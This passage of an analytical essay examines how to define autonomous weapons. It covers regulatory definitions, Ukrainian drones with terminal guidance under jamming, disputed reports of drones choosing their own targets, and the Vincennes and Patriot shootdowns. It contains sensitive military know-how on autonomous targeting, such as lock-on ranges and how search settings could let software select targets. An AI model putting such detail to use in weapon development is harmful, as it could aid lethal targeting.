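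Schraagen models his alternative, bounded autonomy, on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. Simon argued that people have too little memory and attention to find the best choice in a complex situation, so they build a simplified model of it and settle for an option that is good enough. They are still reasoning, but how well they reason depends on the model. Schraagen similarly relaxes Kaber's three requirements. A machine with bounded autonomy may be viable only for a short time and for a few functions, may be independent only within parameters that people have set, and may pursue a mission's goals without having chosen them.

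He then divides a weapon's autonomy into two parts. Platform autonomy is the machine's capacity to select and engage targets by itself. Mission autonomy concerns what the machine should do and within which constraints. He assigns these decisions to people, often hundreds of them, including designers, testers and trainers as well as commanders. The Phalanx itself detects, tracks and fires on targets. People's decisions include the limits on speed and angle, the rules for using force and whether to activate the gun. A crew that expects friendly aircraft can narrow the limits or leave the gun off without altering the machine.

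The term "mission autonomy" is confusing because Schraagen uses it inconsistently. He first assigns it to humans, then treats it as something weapons have in different degrees, writing that a loitering munition's mission autonomy allows it to engage more kinds of target than a guided missile can. "Mission constraints" would be a clearer name for what people decide. Bounded autonomy also covers every current weapon, so the label can't be used to identify the weapons that need special rules. Its advantage is that it draws attention to how tight the bounds are. All four definitions would classify a Phalanx that fires only at objects faster than any aircraft nearby the same way as one that fires at almost anything approaching the ship, though the second is much more dangerous to friendly pilots.

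### A base definition with modules

Lundgren and Wood, in a draft dated 3 November 2026, propose keeping the category of autonomous weapons and refining it for each purpose. They want a neutral base definition that does not prejudge whether such weapons are acceptable or whether any exist yet, and does not tie them to one use, such as killing people.

The American definition is close to what they want, but they find three faults in it. Read literally, it could include animals and even soldiers. During the Second World War, for example, researchers investigated whether bats could carry incendiary devices to Japan. The definition also covers only weapons that "can" select and engage targets, so a rule based on it might not cover a malfunctioning weapon. It is also so broad that it might cover a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda.

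Their own base definition therefore covers machine-based weapon systems that, once activated and working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users then add modules for the features that matter to them. Four modules cover the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to, whether designers meant the weapon to be lethal, and whether it targets people or objects. Others cover features such as movement, swarming and electronic warfare. Filling in some of the modules gives a description of the Phalanx as a weapon against objects, fixed to a ship for its defence, that does not learn in use and finds, tracks and engages its targets autonomously. A drone that hunts individual soldiers would meet the same base definition but differ in nearly every module.

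A regulator could use this description to write a rule that covers weapons that target people but not ships' guns. But the first module reads "autonomy of level n", and whoever writes the definition has to supply the scale. The base definition still does not exclude the chatbot, because it does not define "weapon" or "engage". It does not define "select" either, so the dispute about whether programmers select a Harpy's targets would continue.

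The British Ministry of Defence's 2017 definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood use it as an example of a definition that is not neutral about existing weapons, since none of them met it. The Phalanx, a gun carried on British warships, responds to speed and angle but has no such understanding. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry's aim was political.

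Taddeo and Blanchard, whom they criticise for defining autonomy too narrowly, make much the same criticism of the British definition. The pair cite a House of Lords committee that found it inconsistent with the definitions used by Britain's partners, which focus on whether people intervene. The campaign group Article 36 warned that British promises could "appear progressive" without restricting the development of increasingly autonomous weapons. In 2022 the ministry replaced the doctrine with softer wording that is still narrower than the American definition.

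### Directive 3000.09 in 2026

The 2012 version of the American directive referred to intervention by a "human operator", which the 2023 revision shortened to "operator". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a notice on a Pentagon website, says the core of the policy stayed the same. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some additions but considered several changes to definitions and terms problematic.

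In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In July, Tan argued that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. The deadline passed in September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. Lundgren and Wood's November draft still cites the 2023 text.

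In April 2026 the Pentagon revised a different document, its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg News described the unpublished revision in an article that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine anticipates systems in which artificial intelligence initiates actions while people monitor them, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The Phalanx fires without anyone approving the shot. This is consistent with the official's first claim only if the critical decision is the one to switch the gun on. It is consistent with the second because the gun contains no AI.

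The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would turn many of the directive's definitions and design rules into law, with changes. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and require records detailed enough for a later review. It would also require unmanned weapons to be designed so that they can't select and engage new targets by themselves if they lose communications. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the next Congress convenes, on 3 January 2027 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a member would have to introduce it again.

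The bill restores the term "human operator" and extends the definition of an autonomous weapon to any that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention by, or communication with, such an operator. The directive requires a weapon to "select and engage" targets, but under the bill any one of the three functions is enough. A homing missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular ship engages it without further intervention, so it would be autonomous under one clause of the bill and semi-autonomous under another. The drafters may not have intended this, since the bill's next paragraph returns to "select and engage".

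The bill's main design rules cover both categories, which makes the overlap less important. The rules apply only to weapons that use artificial intelligence to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets, or to propose courses of action. The Phalanx would still be an autonomous weapon under the bill, but these rules would apply to it only if its software met the definition of artificial intelligence that the bill borrows from a 2020 law.

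## Ukrainian drones that finish an attack without a radio link

The attack drones that both armies in Ukraine use most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot crashes the drone and its explosives into a vehicle, a trench or a person, and so needs a radio link until impact. Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile navigation, is software on the drone that takes over for the last part of the flight after the pilot marks a target. An FPV drone with terminal guidance flies by itself mainly because its pilot may lose contact with it, whereas the Phalanx fires by itself because a missile leaves people too little time to react.

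### Why jamming led to terminal guidance

A jammer transmits radio noise on a drone's frequencies so that the drone cannot pick out the pilot's commands. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone, the jammer is 250 metres from it, and both transmit at the same power. The jammer is 20 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 20² = 400 times stronger than the pilot's signal. A small jammer can therefore protect the vehicle that carries it, and the pilot is most likely to lose contact with the drone just before it hits.

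Russian units place portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and use larger ones with generators to cover wider areas. These figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Jammers had spread to trenches and ordinary vehicles by 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Ukrainian forces also use jammers, which sometimes cut off their own drones, so both sides have the same reason to want drones that can finish an attack without their pilots.

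Terminal guidance also solves problems other than jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and a truck doing 36 kilometres per hour moves 20 to 30 metres in that time. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* explains that the Hornet, a longer-range drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose its connection when it dives steeply.

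### From the pilot's choice to the impact

Drone manufacturers described the VGI-9 to CSIS as one of the most widely used guidance systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, which stops an enemy who captures the drone from using its targeting function. She then flies the drone by hand towards the front while the screen shows her how bad the interference is. If jamming starts on the way, she can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. She searches the video for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The software then flies the drone down to the point she selected. She can make small corrections while the link lasts, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank, but the drone continues its attack even if the link fails.

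A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, does much the same with a camera and a small computer board that together cost $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target's movement, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

In both systems, the pilot makes the final choice of target when she locks on. The drone therefore counts as semi-autonomous under the American definition, even if the radio link is then lost. According to Breaking Defense's (2025) report on Bondar's study, the software controls the last 100 to 1,000 metres of the flight. At 25 metres per second, that would take 4 to 40 seconds.

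A soldier can surrender or be badly wounded in 40 seconds. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reports that the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and that a Red Cross legal adviser doubts machines can recognise the signs. A pilot who still has video might see a white flag, but it is less clear that she could act on it. CSIS writes that Ukrainian operators can generally override autonomous functions, but its account of the VGI-9 mentions only small corrections after lock-on.

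Locking on later leaves less time for such changes and gives the pilot a better view, but raises the risk of losing the link first. Suppose a cheap camera spreads a 90-degree view over 720 pixels. At 1,000 metres the view is 2,000 metres wide, so a six-metre truck covers about two pixels. At 200 metres it covers eleven. A two-pixel truck is a smudge, and enlarging the picture adds no detail, so a pilot who wants to choose a target from a kilometre away needs a sharper camera or a narrower view.

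### When the software loses the target

Smoke or a row of trees may hide the truck after the pilot has locked on. The software then has to find it again, which developers call reacquisition. If the truck was moving at 10 metres per second when it disappeared, it may be anywhere within 30 metres of that point after 3 seconds, and anywhere within 200 metres after 20, an area about 44 times as large. A drone that finds one truck in the smaller area has probably found the pilot's truck. If it finds three in the larger area, the software has to choose the best match, which may be a truck that the pilot never saw.

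An occasional mistake of this kind would not make the weapon autonomous under the American definition, which depends on what its makers and users intend. The weapon would count as autonomous if its software were allowed to attack any truck when it could not find the one the pilot chose, because the pilot would then have chosen only a type of target and a place, and the drone would select the target. The classification could therefore depend on two settings, how many seconds the software may keep searching and how close a match it requires.

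Some drones may search for their own targets. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks full autonomy is some way off because he expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. An operator, he says, can guide the drone to an area before it loses contact and starts looking for a target by itself. But an operator who chooses only the area does no more than the crew that launches a Harpy.

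### How common, how far and how accurate

Ukrainian units' use of terminal guidance in combat is well established, since both soldiers and manufacturers describe it. The evidence for the figures in this table is much weaker, and no independent test of any of them appears to be public.

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of nearly 2 million drones in 2024 had AI guidance | CSIS | Procurement, not flights |
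| Missions succeed 10–15% of the time by hand, or 30–50% with highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, to CSIS | Interviews |
| Autonomous navigation raises success from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS | A study based on interviews |
| Pilots hit 30–50% of the time by hand in 2024, and new pilots as little as 10% | A Ukrainian official, to Reuters | The official's statement |
| Drones lock on from 1 kilometre on average in combat, and 2 in ideal conditions | CSIS | A study based on interviews |
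| A drone locks on from 1 kilometre, flies by itself for up to 3 and hits within about 90 centimetres | ZIR, a Ukrainian company | The maker's claim |

The 2024 figure of about 0.5 per cent includes only drones that definitely had AI guidance, and the share has clearly grown since. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that many drones now have target lock, but "many" could mean anything from a tenth of them to most of them.

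The hit rates are less certain than they are usually taken to be. The Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024 also predicted that AI would bring hit rates of around 80%, months before CSIS reported that rate as already achieved. CSIS also says that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% could be an increase of anywhere from 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the improvement is between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

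Success rates also depend on whether they count every drone launched or only those whose pilots sighted a target. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before their pilots can see a target, and hits with 45 of the other 60, its success rate is 75% per target sighted but only 45% per launch. Comparing the 75% with a manual rate per launch would overstate the software's benefit, because it leaves out losses in a part of the flight that the software did not control. Hits are loosely defined too. Operators told CSIS that they expect a drone to strike within a "reasonable" radius, which is enough to hit a tank somewhere but perhaps not to destroy it. ZIR's claim of 90 centimetres is much more precise.

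CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can now do the work of eight or nine. This fits the percentages, since a unit needs an average of about 8 attempts (1/0.12) for one success at a 12% rate and about 1.3 (1/0.75) at 75%. But if somebody calculated the CSIS figure from these same rates, it adds little support for them.

The distance a drone flies by itself is a poor guide to how much of an attack its software controls. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, can fly parts of its route by itself on missions against targets more than 1,250 kilometres away, but according to CSIS, an operator mostly steers the final approach by hand. With an FPV drone that has terminal guidance, an operator flies the drone towards the target and software steers the final approach, which is perhaps a thousandth of the distance.

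### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that software had chosen its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence from a New York Times article. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the fatal drone's group of about six sent no radio signals. Inside, investigators found a small Nvidia computer with terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object to attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone to that petrol station, and its software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone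 failed to get round a building and did not reach the tanks.

The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody controlled the drone at the end of the attack. It does not show that the drone chose a target, because a drone without an antenna could also fly to a fixed point. The claim that it chose a target depends on the code, and the people who read the code belong to one side in the war. The New York Times's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

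Meduza's description, "fully autonomous", may be too strong even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail. If operators sent the drone to destroy the tanks at one petrol station, they selected a specific group of targets and the software picked one of them, as happens when a pilot releases the sensor fuzed weapon over vehicles she has chosen. If the drone would have attacked anything on its list that it met, it selected its own target. The absence of a radio link does not show which of these happened.

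A Ukrainian claim would be a clearer case, if it is true. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist that in 2024 his drones were sent to the front in a mode that attacked whatever they found in a given area. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) puts their number at ten. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the company has not repeated the trial and that the drones sent back no video. Operating without a radio link would make the drones autonomous, but it also left them unable to transmit any record of what they hit. The claim therefore rests largely on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in it.

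In August 2026 Zhluktenko said that every system then on the battlefield kept a human in the loop to a significant degree. But Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had said that Ukrainian forces were testing software in Crimea that selects targets independently. These statements are compatible only if tests in occupied territory don't count as deployment.

### What a software update can change

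ZIR's module already detects possible targets by itself, and its software can recognise objects including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. The company is also working with an open-source autopilot that can accept a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone. A single condition in the program may therefore determine whether a drone that has outlined a tank waits for the pilot or dives at it. Because the software also recognises civilian cars, whether the drone attacked them would depend on a separate list of what it may attack.

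The Fourth Law has, in effect, published a plan for crossing this line. It told CSIS that terminal guidance is the first of five stages. The second and third are automatic bomb release and automatic targeting, after which a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The last two are navigation without GPS and automatic take-off and landing. The company says its recognition networks already run on very cheap hardware. A drone's independence can also vary from one flight to the next. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers have described the Bumblebee, a drone made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, as able to work with or without a pilot.

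A definition that sorts weapons by model cannot account for such changes. The American definition can in theory, because it classifies a system by what it can do once somebody has activated it, and new software can change that. Officials would have to classify a weapon again whenever its software, settings or orders changed. Ukrainian developers often retrain their recognition software to keep up with Russian decoys and camouflage. Most of those updates would not change the drone's category, but officials would have to check each one.

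Outsiders would have an even harder time. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the Russian code only because it wasn't encrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs to keep Russian engineers from copying it, so an inspector with a captured drone might be unable to tell whether it waits for a pilot's command. A pilot can't control a drone with no antenna after launch, whatever its software, but a drone with an antenna may or may not need a pilot.

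### Still semi-autonomous, or a step towards target selection?

The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and lacked the reasoning to adapt to the battlefield without people. The need for an operator is a good reason to call a drone with target lock semi-autonomous, and most drones in Ukraine still seem to need one. The lack of reasoning is irrelevant to that classification, because a weapon can select targets without reasoning, as the Harpy does, and a drone can select targets even if it chooses them badly.

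Others stress how little separates these drones from autonomous ones. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, calls the gap narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI-decided" attacks as collapsing. This is a fair description of the engineering, but it doesn't show that the difference in who chooses the target has become small. A pilot who marks a truck can notice that it is an ambulance, which isn't possible if the pilot marks only a square on a map and the drone picks the target within it.

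Whether armies let drones select their own targets depends partly on how far jammers reach compared with the range at which a pilot can lock on to a target. With a jammer that reaches 300 metres and a lock that works from 1,000, the pilot has 700 metres in which to choose, or 28 seconds at 25 metres per second. Terminal guidance is then enough, and jamming gives the army no reason to let the drone select. If jammers reached 1,500 metres, the link would fail before the pilot could lock on, and the army would have to find a link that survives jamming, extend the range of the lock, or leave the choice to the software.

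UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, also sees autonomy as a way for one person to run many drones at once. A pilot who has to find and mark every target can handle only a few drones at a time, however good the radio link.

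## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Trained people were supervising the weapons in all of these cases. The Vincennes's computers tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misjudged what it was. In the Patriot shootdowns, the software misclassified the friendly aircraft as missiles and the crews did not stop the attacks.

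### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis can track many aircraft at once, but its makers never claimed that it could identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to work out the type, and the captain turned a key to authorise the launch. Because a person selected the target, Aegis was not operating as an autonomous weapon that day under the American definition.

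Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's position second by second and many of the buttons the crew pressed. It did not have the airliner's flight recorder, which Iran had not supplied.

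On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, some of which had fired at its helicopter. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight's route led towards the ship. American orders for the region required crews to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator gave the Airbus that label soon after take-off.

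An aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code. The airliner sent one in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. About three minutes into the flight, an operator announced a second code, this one in Mode II, a military mode. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner never sent it. Fogarty concluded that the operator's query device was still set to the area around the airport, because he had to move it by hand to follow an aircraft, and that it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system never held a Mode II code for the airliner, but the crew had heard "F-14", and one of them attached that name to the track on the large screens.

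Captain William Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. The crew radioed warnings and got no answer. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited, because nobody had detected signals from a fighter's radar. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Then a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Rogers turned the firing key, and the first missile hit the Airbus 38 seconds later, while it was still climbing.

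### What the tapes recorded and what the crew remembered

The table sets the altitudes on the ship's tapes beside what crew members later told Fogarty's team.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 to 11,400 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | Hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
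| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The airliner fell through 7,800 feet on its way into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Some of the crew seem to have remembered a later reading as an earlier one, so their memories are weak evidence of what their screens showed before the launch. It is still fairly clear that somebody reported a descent, since Rogers and several others remembered hearing it.

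Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that people convinced a fighter was attacking may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer called out distances and his listeners took them for altitudes. If he called out "eleven, ten, nine" as the correct distances in miles, they could have heard an alarming descent in thousands of feet.

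The displays made such a mistake hard to catch. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. Smaller readouts at the consoles showed the current altitude as a number, but not its rate of change. The airliner climbed from 11,230 feet at 16 nautical miles away to 12,000 feet at 14, which took 19 seconds at about 380 knots. To see the climb, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with another some seconds later.

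A single reading of 12,000 feet would have contradicted a report that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet, but not a report that it had just begun to descend. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation report, therefore went too far in thinking that a quick look at the readout would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation report after Crist, recommended looking into displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

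Track numbering may have added to the confusion. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another American ship had given it. Three minutes later, a British ship on the shared data network used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft flying at 448 knots more than 100 miles away, and somebody at a console on the Vincennes looked at that track for five seconds. Two of the crew later recalled the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, but the tapes showed about 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have asked about the old number, 4474. The similar speeds may be a coincidence.

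### Machine, crew and command in 1988

Fogarty judged the performance of Aegis excellent, and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Examining only the machine therefore shows that the crew had the right information, but not why they failed to use it. It can also miss flaws in the machine's design. The query device that stayed pointed at the airport and the large screens that didn't show altitude were both working as designed. A fully automatic ship might still have shot down the airliner, because somebody would have had to write rules for what it could fire at, and the orders in force started from the assumption that anything from Iran was hostile.

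An account based only on human error would also include the petty officer's false reports and a senior officer's failure to check them. Crist severely criticized the senior officer, who had served on the ship for five years and had a readout directly in front of him. These errors explain how bad information reached Rogers, but not why nobody else was in a position to catch it.

Before the ship reached the Gulf, Rogers had reorganised his crew. He seated his best air-defence officer beside him as an adviser and had a less experienced officer, who had qualified only through on-the-job training, coordinate the ship's own air defence. Crist concluded that the reorganisation removed a check on what the operators were reporting. The adviser also had to handle radio reports to headquarters on the sea and air situations, which in Fogarty's view made him less able to assess the aircraft independently.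 The tapes suggest that the new coordinator was struggling. In the last two minutes, an operator pressed a button more than twenty times to request missile guidance before the coordinator completed the authorisation. The coordinator repeatedly pressed "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon.

Rogers also practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless the commander objects. He supervised his officers much as an operator on the loop supervises a machine. His attention was on the gunboats, and he received conclusions such as "F-14" and "descending" with little chance to see the data behind them.

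The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, tracked the same airliner. Two of its crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight, and its captain judged that it was no threat. The comparison is imperfect, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading straight for it. Still, it shows that a crew could read the radar data without concluding that the aircraft was an attacking fighter.

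The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal, while the chairman thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The chairman held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, whereas Fogarty had written only that Iran shared responsibility. A White House statement attributed the accident ultimately to the war between Iran and Iraq (Reagan Library, 1988). The reviewers all accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he was told. The US Department of Defense instructed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure that Crist had reported.

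### Two friendly aircraft in Iraq

A Patriot battery consists of a ground-based radar, control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. The batteries' main task in 2003 was to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars as the Harpy does.

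On the night of 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software classified objects partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

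Problems with both the Tornado and the Patriot battery contributed to the identification failure. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The transponder therefore did not answer in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, and an answer would have prevented the attack. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which may be why it had trouble getting the codes. Without that equipment, the battery also had no direct link to its headquarters, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

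One delayed shipment may thus have weakened two safeguards that looked separate, and the faulty transponder may have done the same. If both modes shared a power supply, they were not functionally independent, and the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 even with the codes loaded. The British inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired without an operator's approval.

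The best account of the F/A-18's loss is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

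It is less clear which mode the battery was using when it shot down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode, whereas Hawley connects both accidents with automatic operation. The crew may therefore have approved the shot or failed to veto it. Either way, they had a minute to act, had received no transponder reply, and saw a symbol on the screen for an incoming missile.

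### What the inquiries blamed

An explanation based only on machine error has more support in the Patriot cases than in the 1988 Vincennes case, because the Patriot software misclassified one aircraft and tracked a missile that was not there. An explanation based on human error would also cite a crew that fired too early and a director who gave an order without understanding its effect. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement, and their training explains much of their haste. The British inquiry found that instructors taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and drilled them on generic threats rather than on false alarms or the missiles Iraq had.

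The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, first criticised the transponders' Mode 4, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. The board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the will to fix it. It then criticised the weak connections between air-defence systems, and then the Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

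A rough calculation supports the board's last point. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and about 60 Patriot units were deployed. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million chances for a mistake, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three wrongful engagements. The real number of encounters was lower because no unit observed every flight. But there were only nine Iraqi missiles to engage, so two errors made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts.

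The US Army's inquiry found that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He puts more weight on the Army's decisions after the 1991 Gulf War to rely increasingly on automatic mode while shortening training and staffing the batteries with less experienced crews. The British inquiry named eight groups of contributing factors without ranking them, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

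### Why a supervisor was not enough

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent information that could have helped them notice the error. The flight profile, the classification and the missing reply all reached them through the Patriot, and they had a poor link to anyone with a wider view. As an invented example, suppose software misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 10,000. A supervisor with independent information who catches nine in ten of these errors reduces the rate of uncaught errors to one in 100,000. If she can only reread the same screen and catches one in ten, the rate is nine in 100,000.

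A supervisor also has to know what the machine will do next. The tactical director could do more than veto a launch, because nothing could fire until he brought the launchers to ready. He lost that control because he had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The standby procedure was meant to add human control, but it turned his routine command to prepare the launchers into a command to fire.

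People are also poor at watching for rare events over long periods. An American general described a Patriot crew's work to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that such a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He disagrees with the Defense Science Board, whose main remedy was more operator involvement and control. The board also asked for new software, displays and training, without which requiring an extra approval from the operator would have added little.

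He would keep automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot. He objects that Patriot's version came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. The Patriot mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, short of halting it.

Rogers would have done better to rely on his computers, while the Patriot crews relied on theirs too much. Telling crews to trust automation more, or less, would correct one failure at the risk of the other. Both crews needed a quick way to check a particular claim, such as "it is descending" or "it is a missile", against something independent of the person or machine that made it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators in air defence, examines both cases alongside the shooting down of airliners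 over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

### Could anybody have corrected the causes beforehand?

Explaining an accident in terms of the whole system can turn into listing everything that was present. Stress, the gun battle and the Iran–Iraq war all contributed to the loss of Flight 655, but no engineer or instructor could have removed them. A cause is more useful to know about if somebody could have recognised it before the accident and made the accident less likely by changing it.

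Several causes of the Patriot accidents meet this standard. Exercises had shown that Mode 4 performed poorly. Planners could have narrowed the classification criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have, as the British inquiry said they should. The dangers of automatic mode were also known. Hawley reports near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automation. By his account, a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him years later that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The evidence for this warning is largely Hawley's own testimony, though the laboratory published a version of the paper in 2005. He also says that his field can predict what kinds of error people will make, but hardly when or how often.

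Some causes of the 1988 accident were also correctable. The order to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy could be changed without new technology, and Crist undertook to correct it afterwards. When the chairman and the defence secretary visited a mock-up of Aegis, they noticed, with what the chairman called inexperienced eyes, that the displays gave a captain no good way to separate crucial information from the rest. The reorganisation of the crew is harder to judge. Crist thought that Rogers could not have foreseen its effect from earlier drills, but the drills themselves may have been inadequate.

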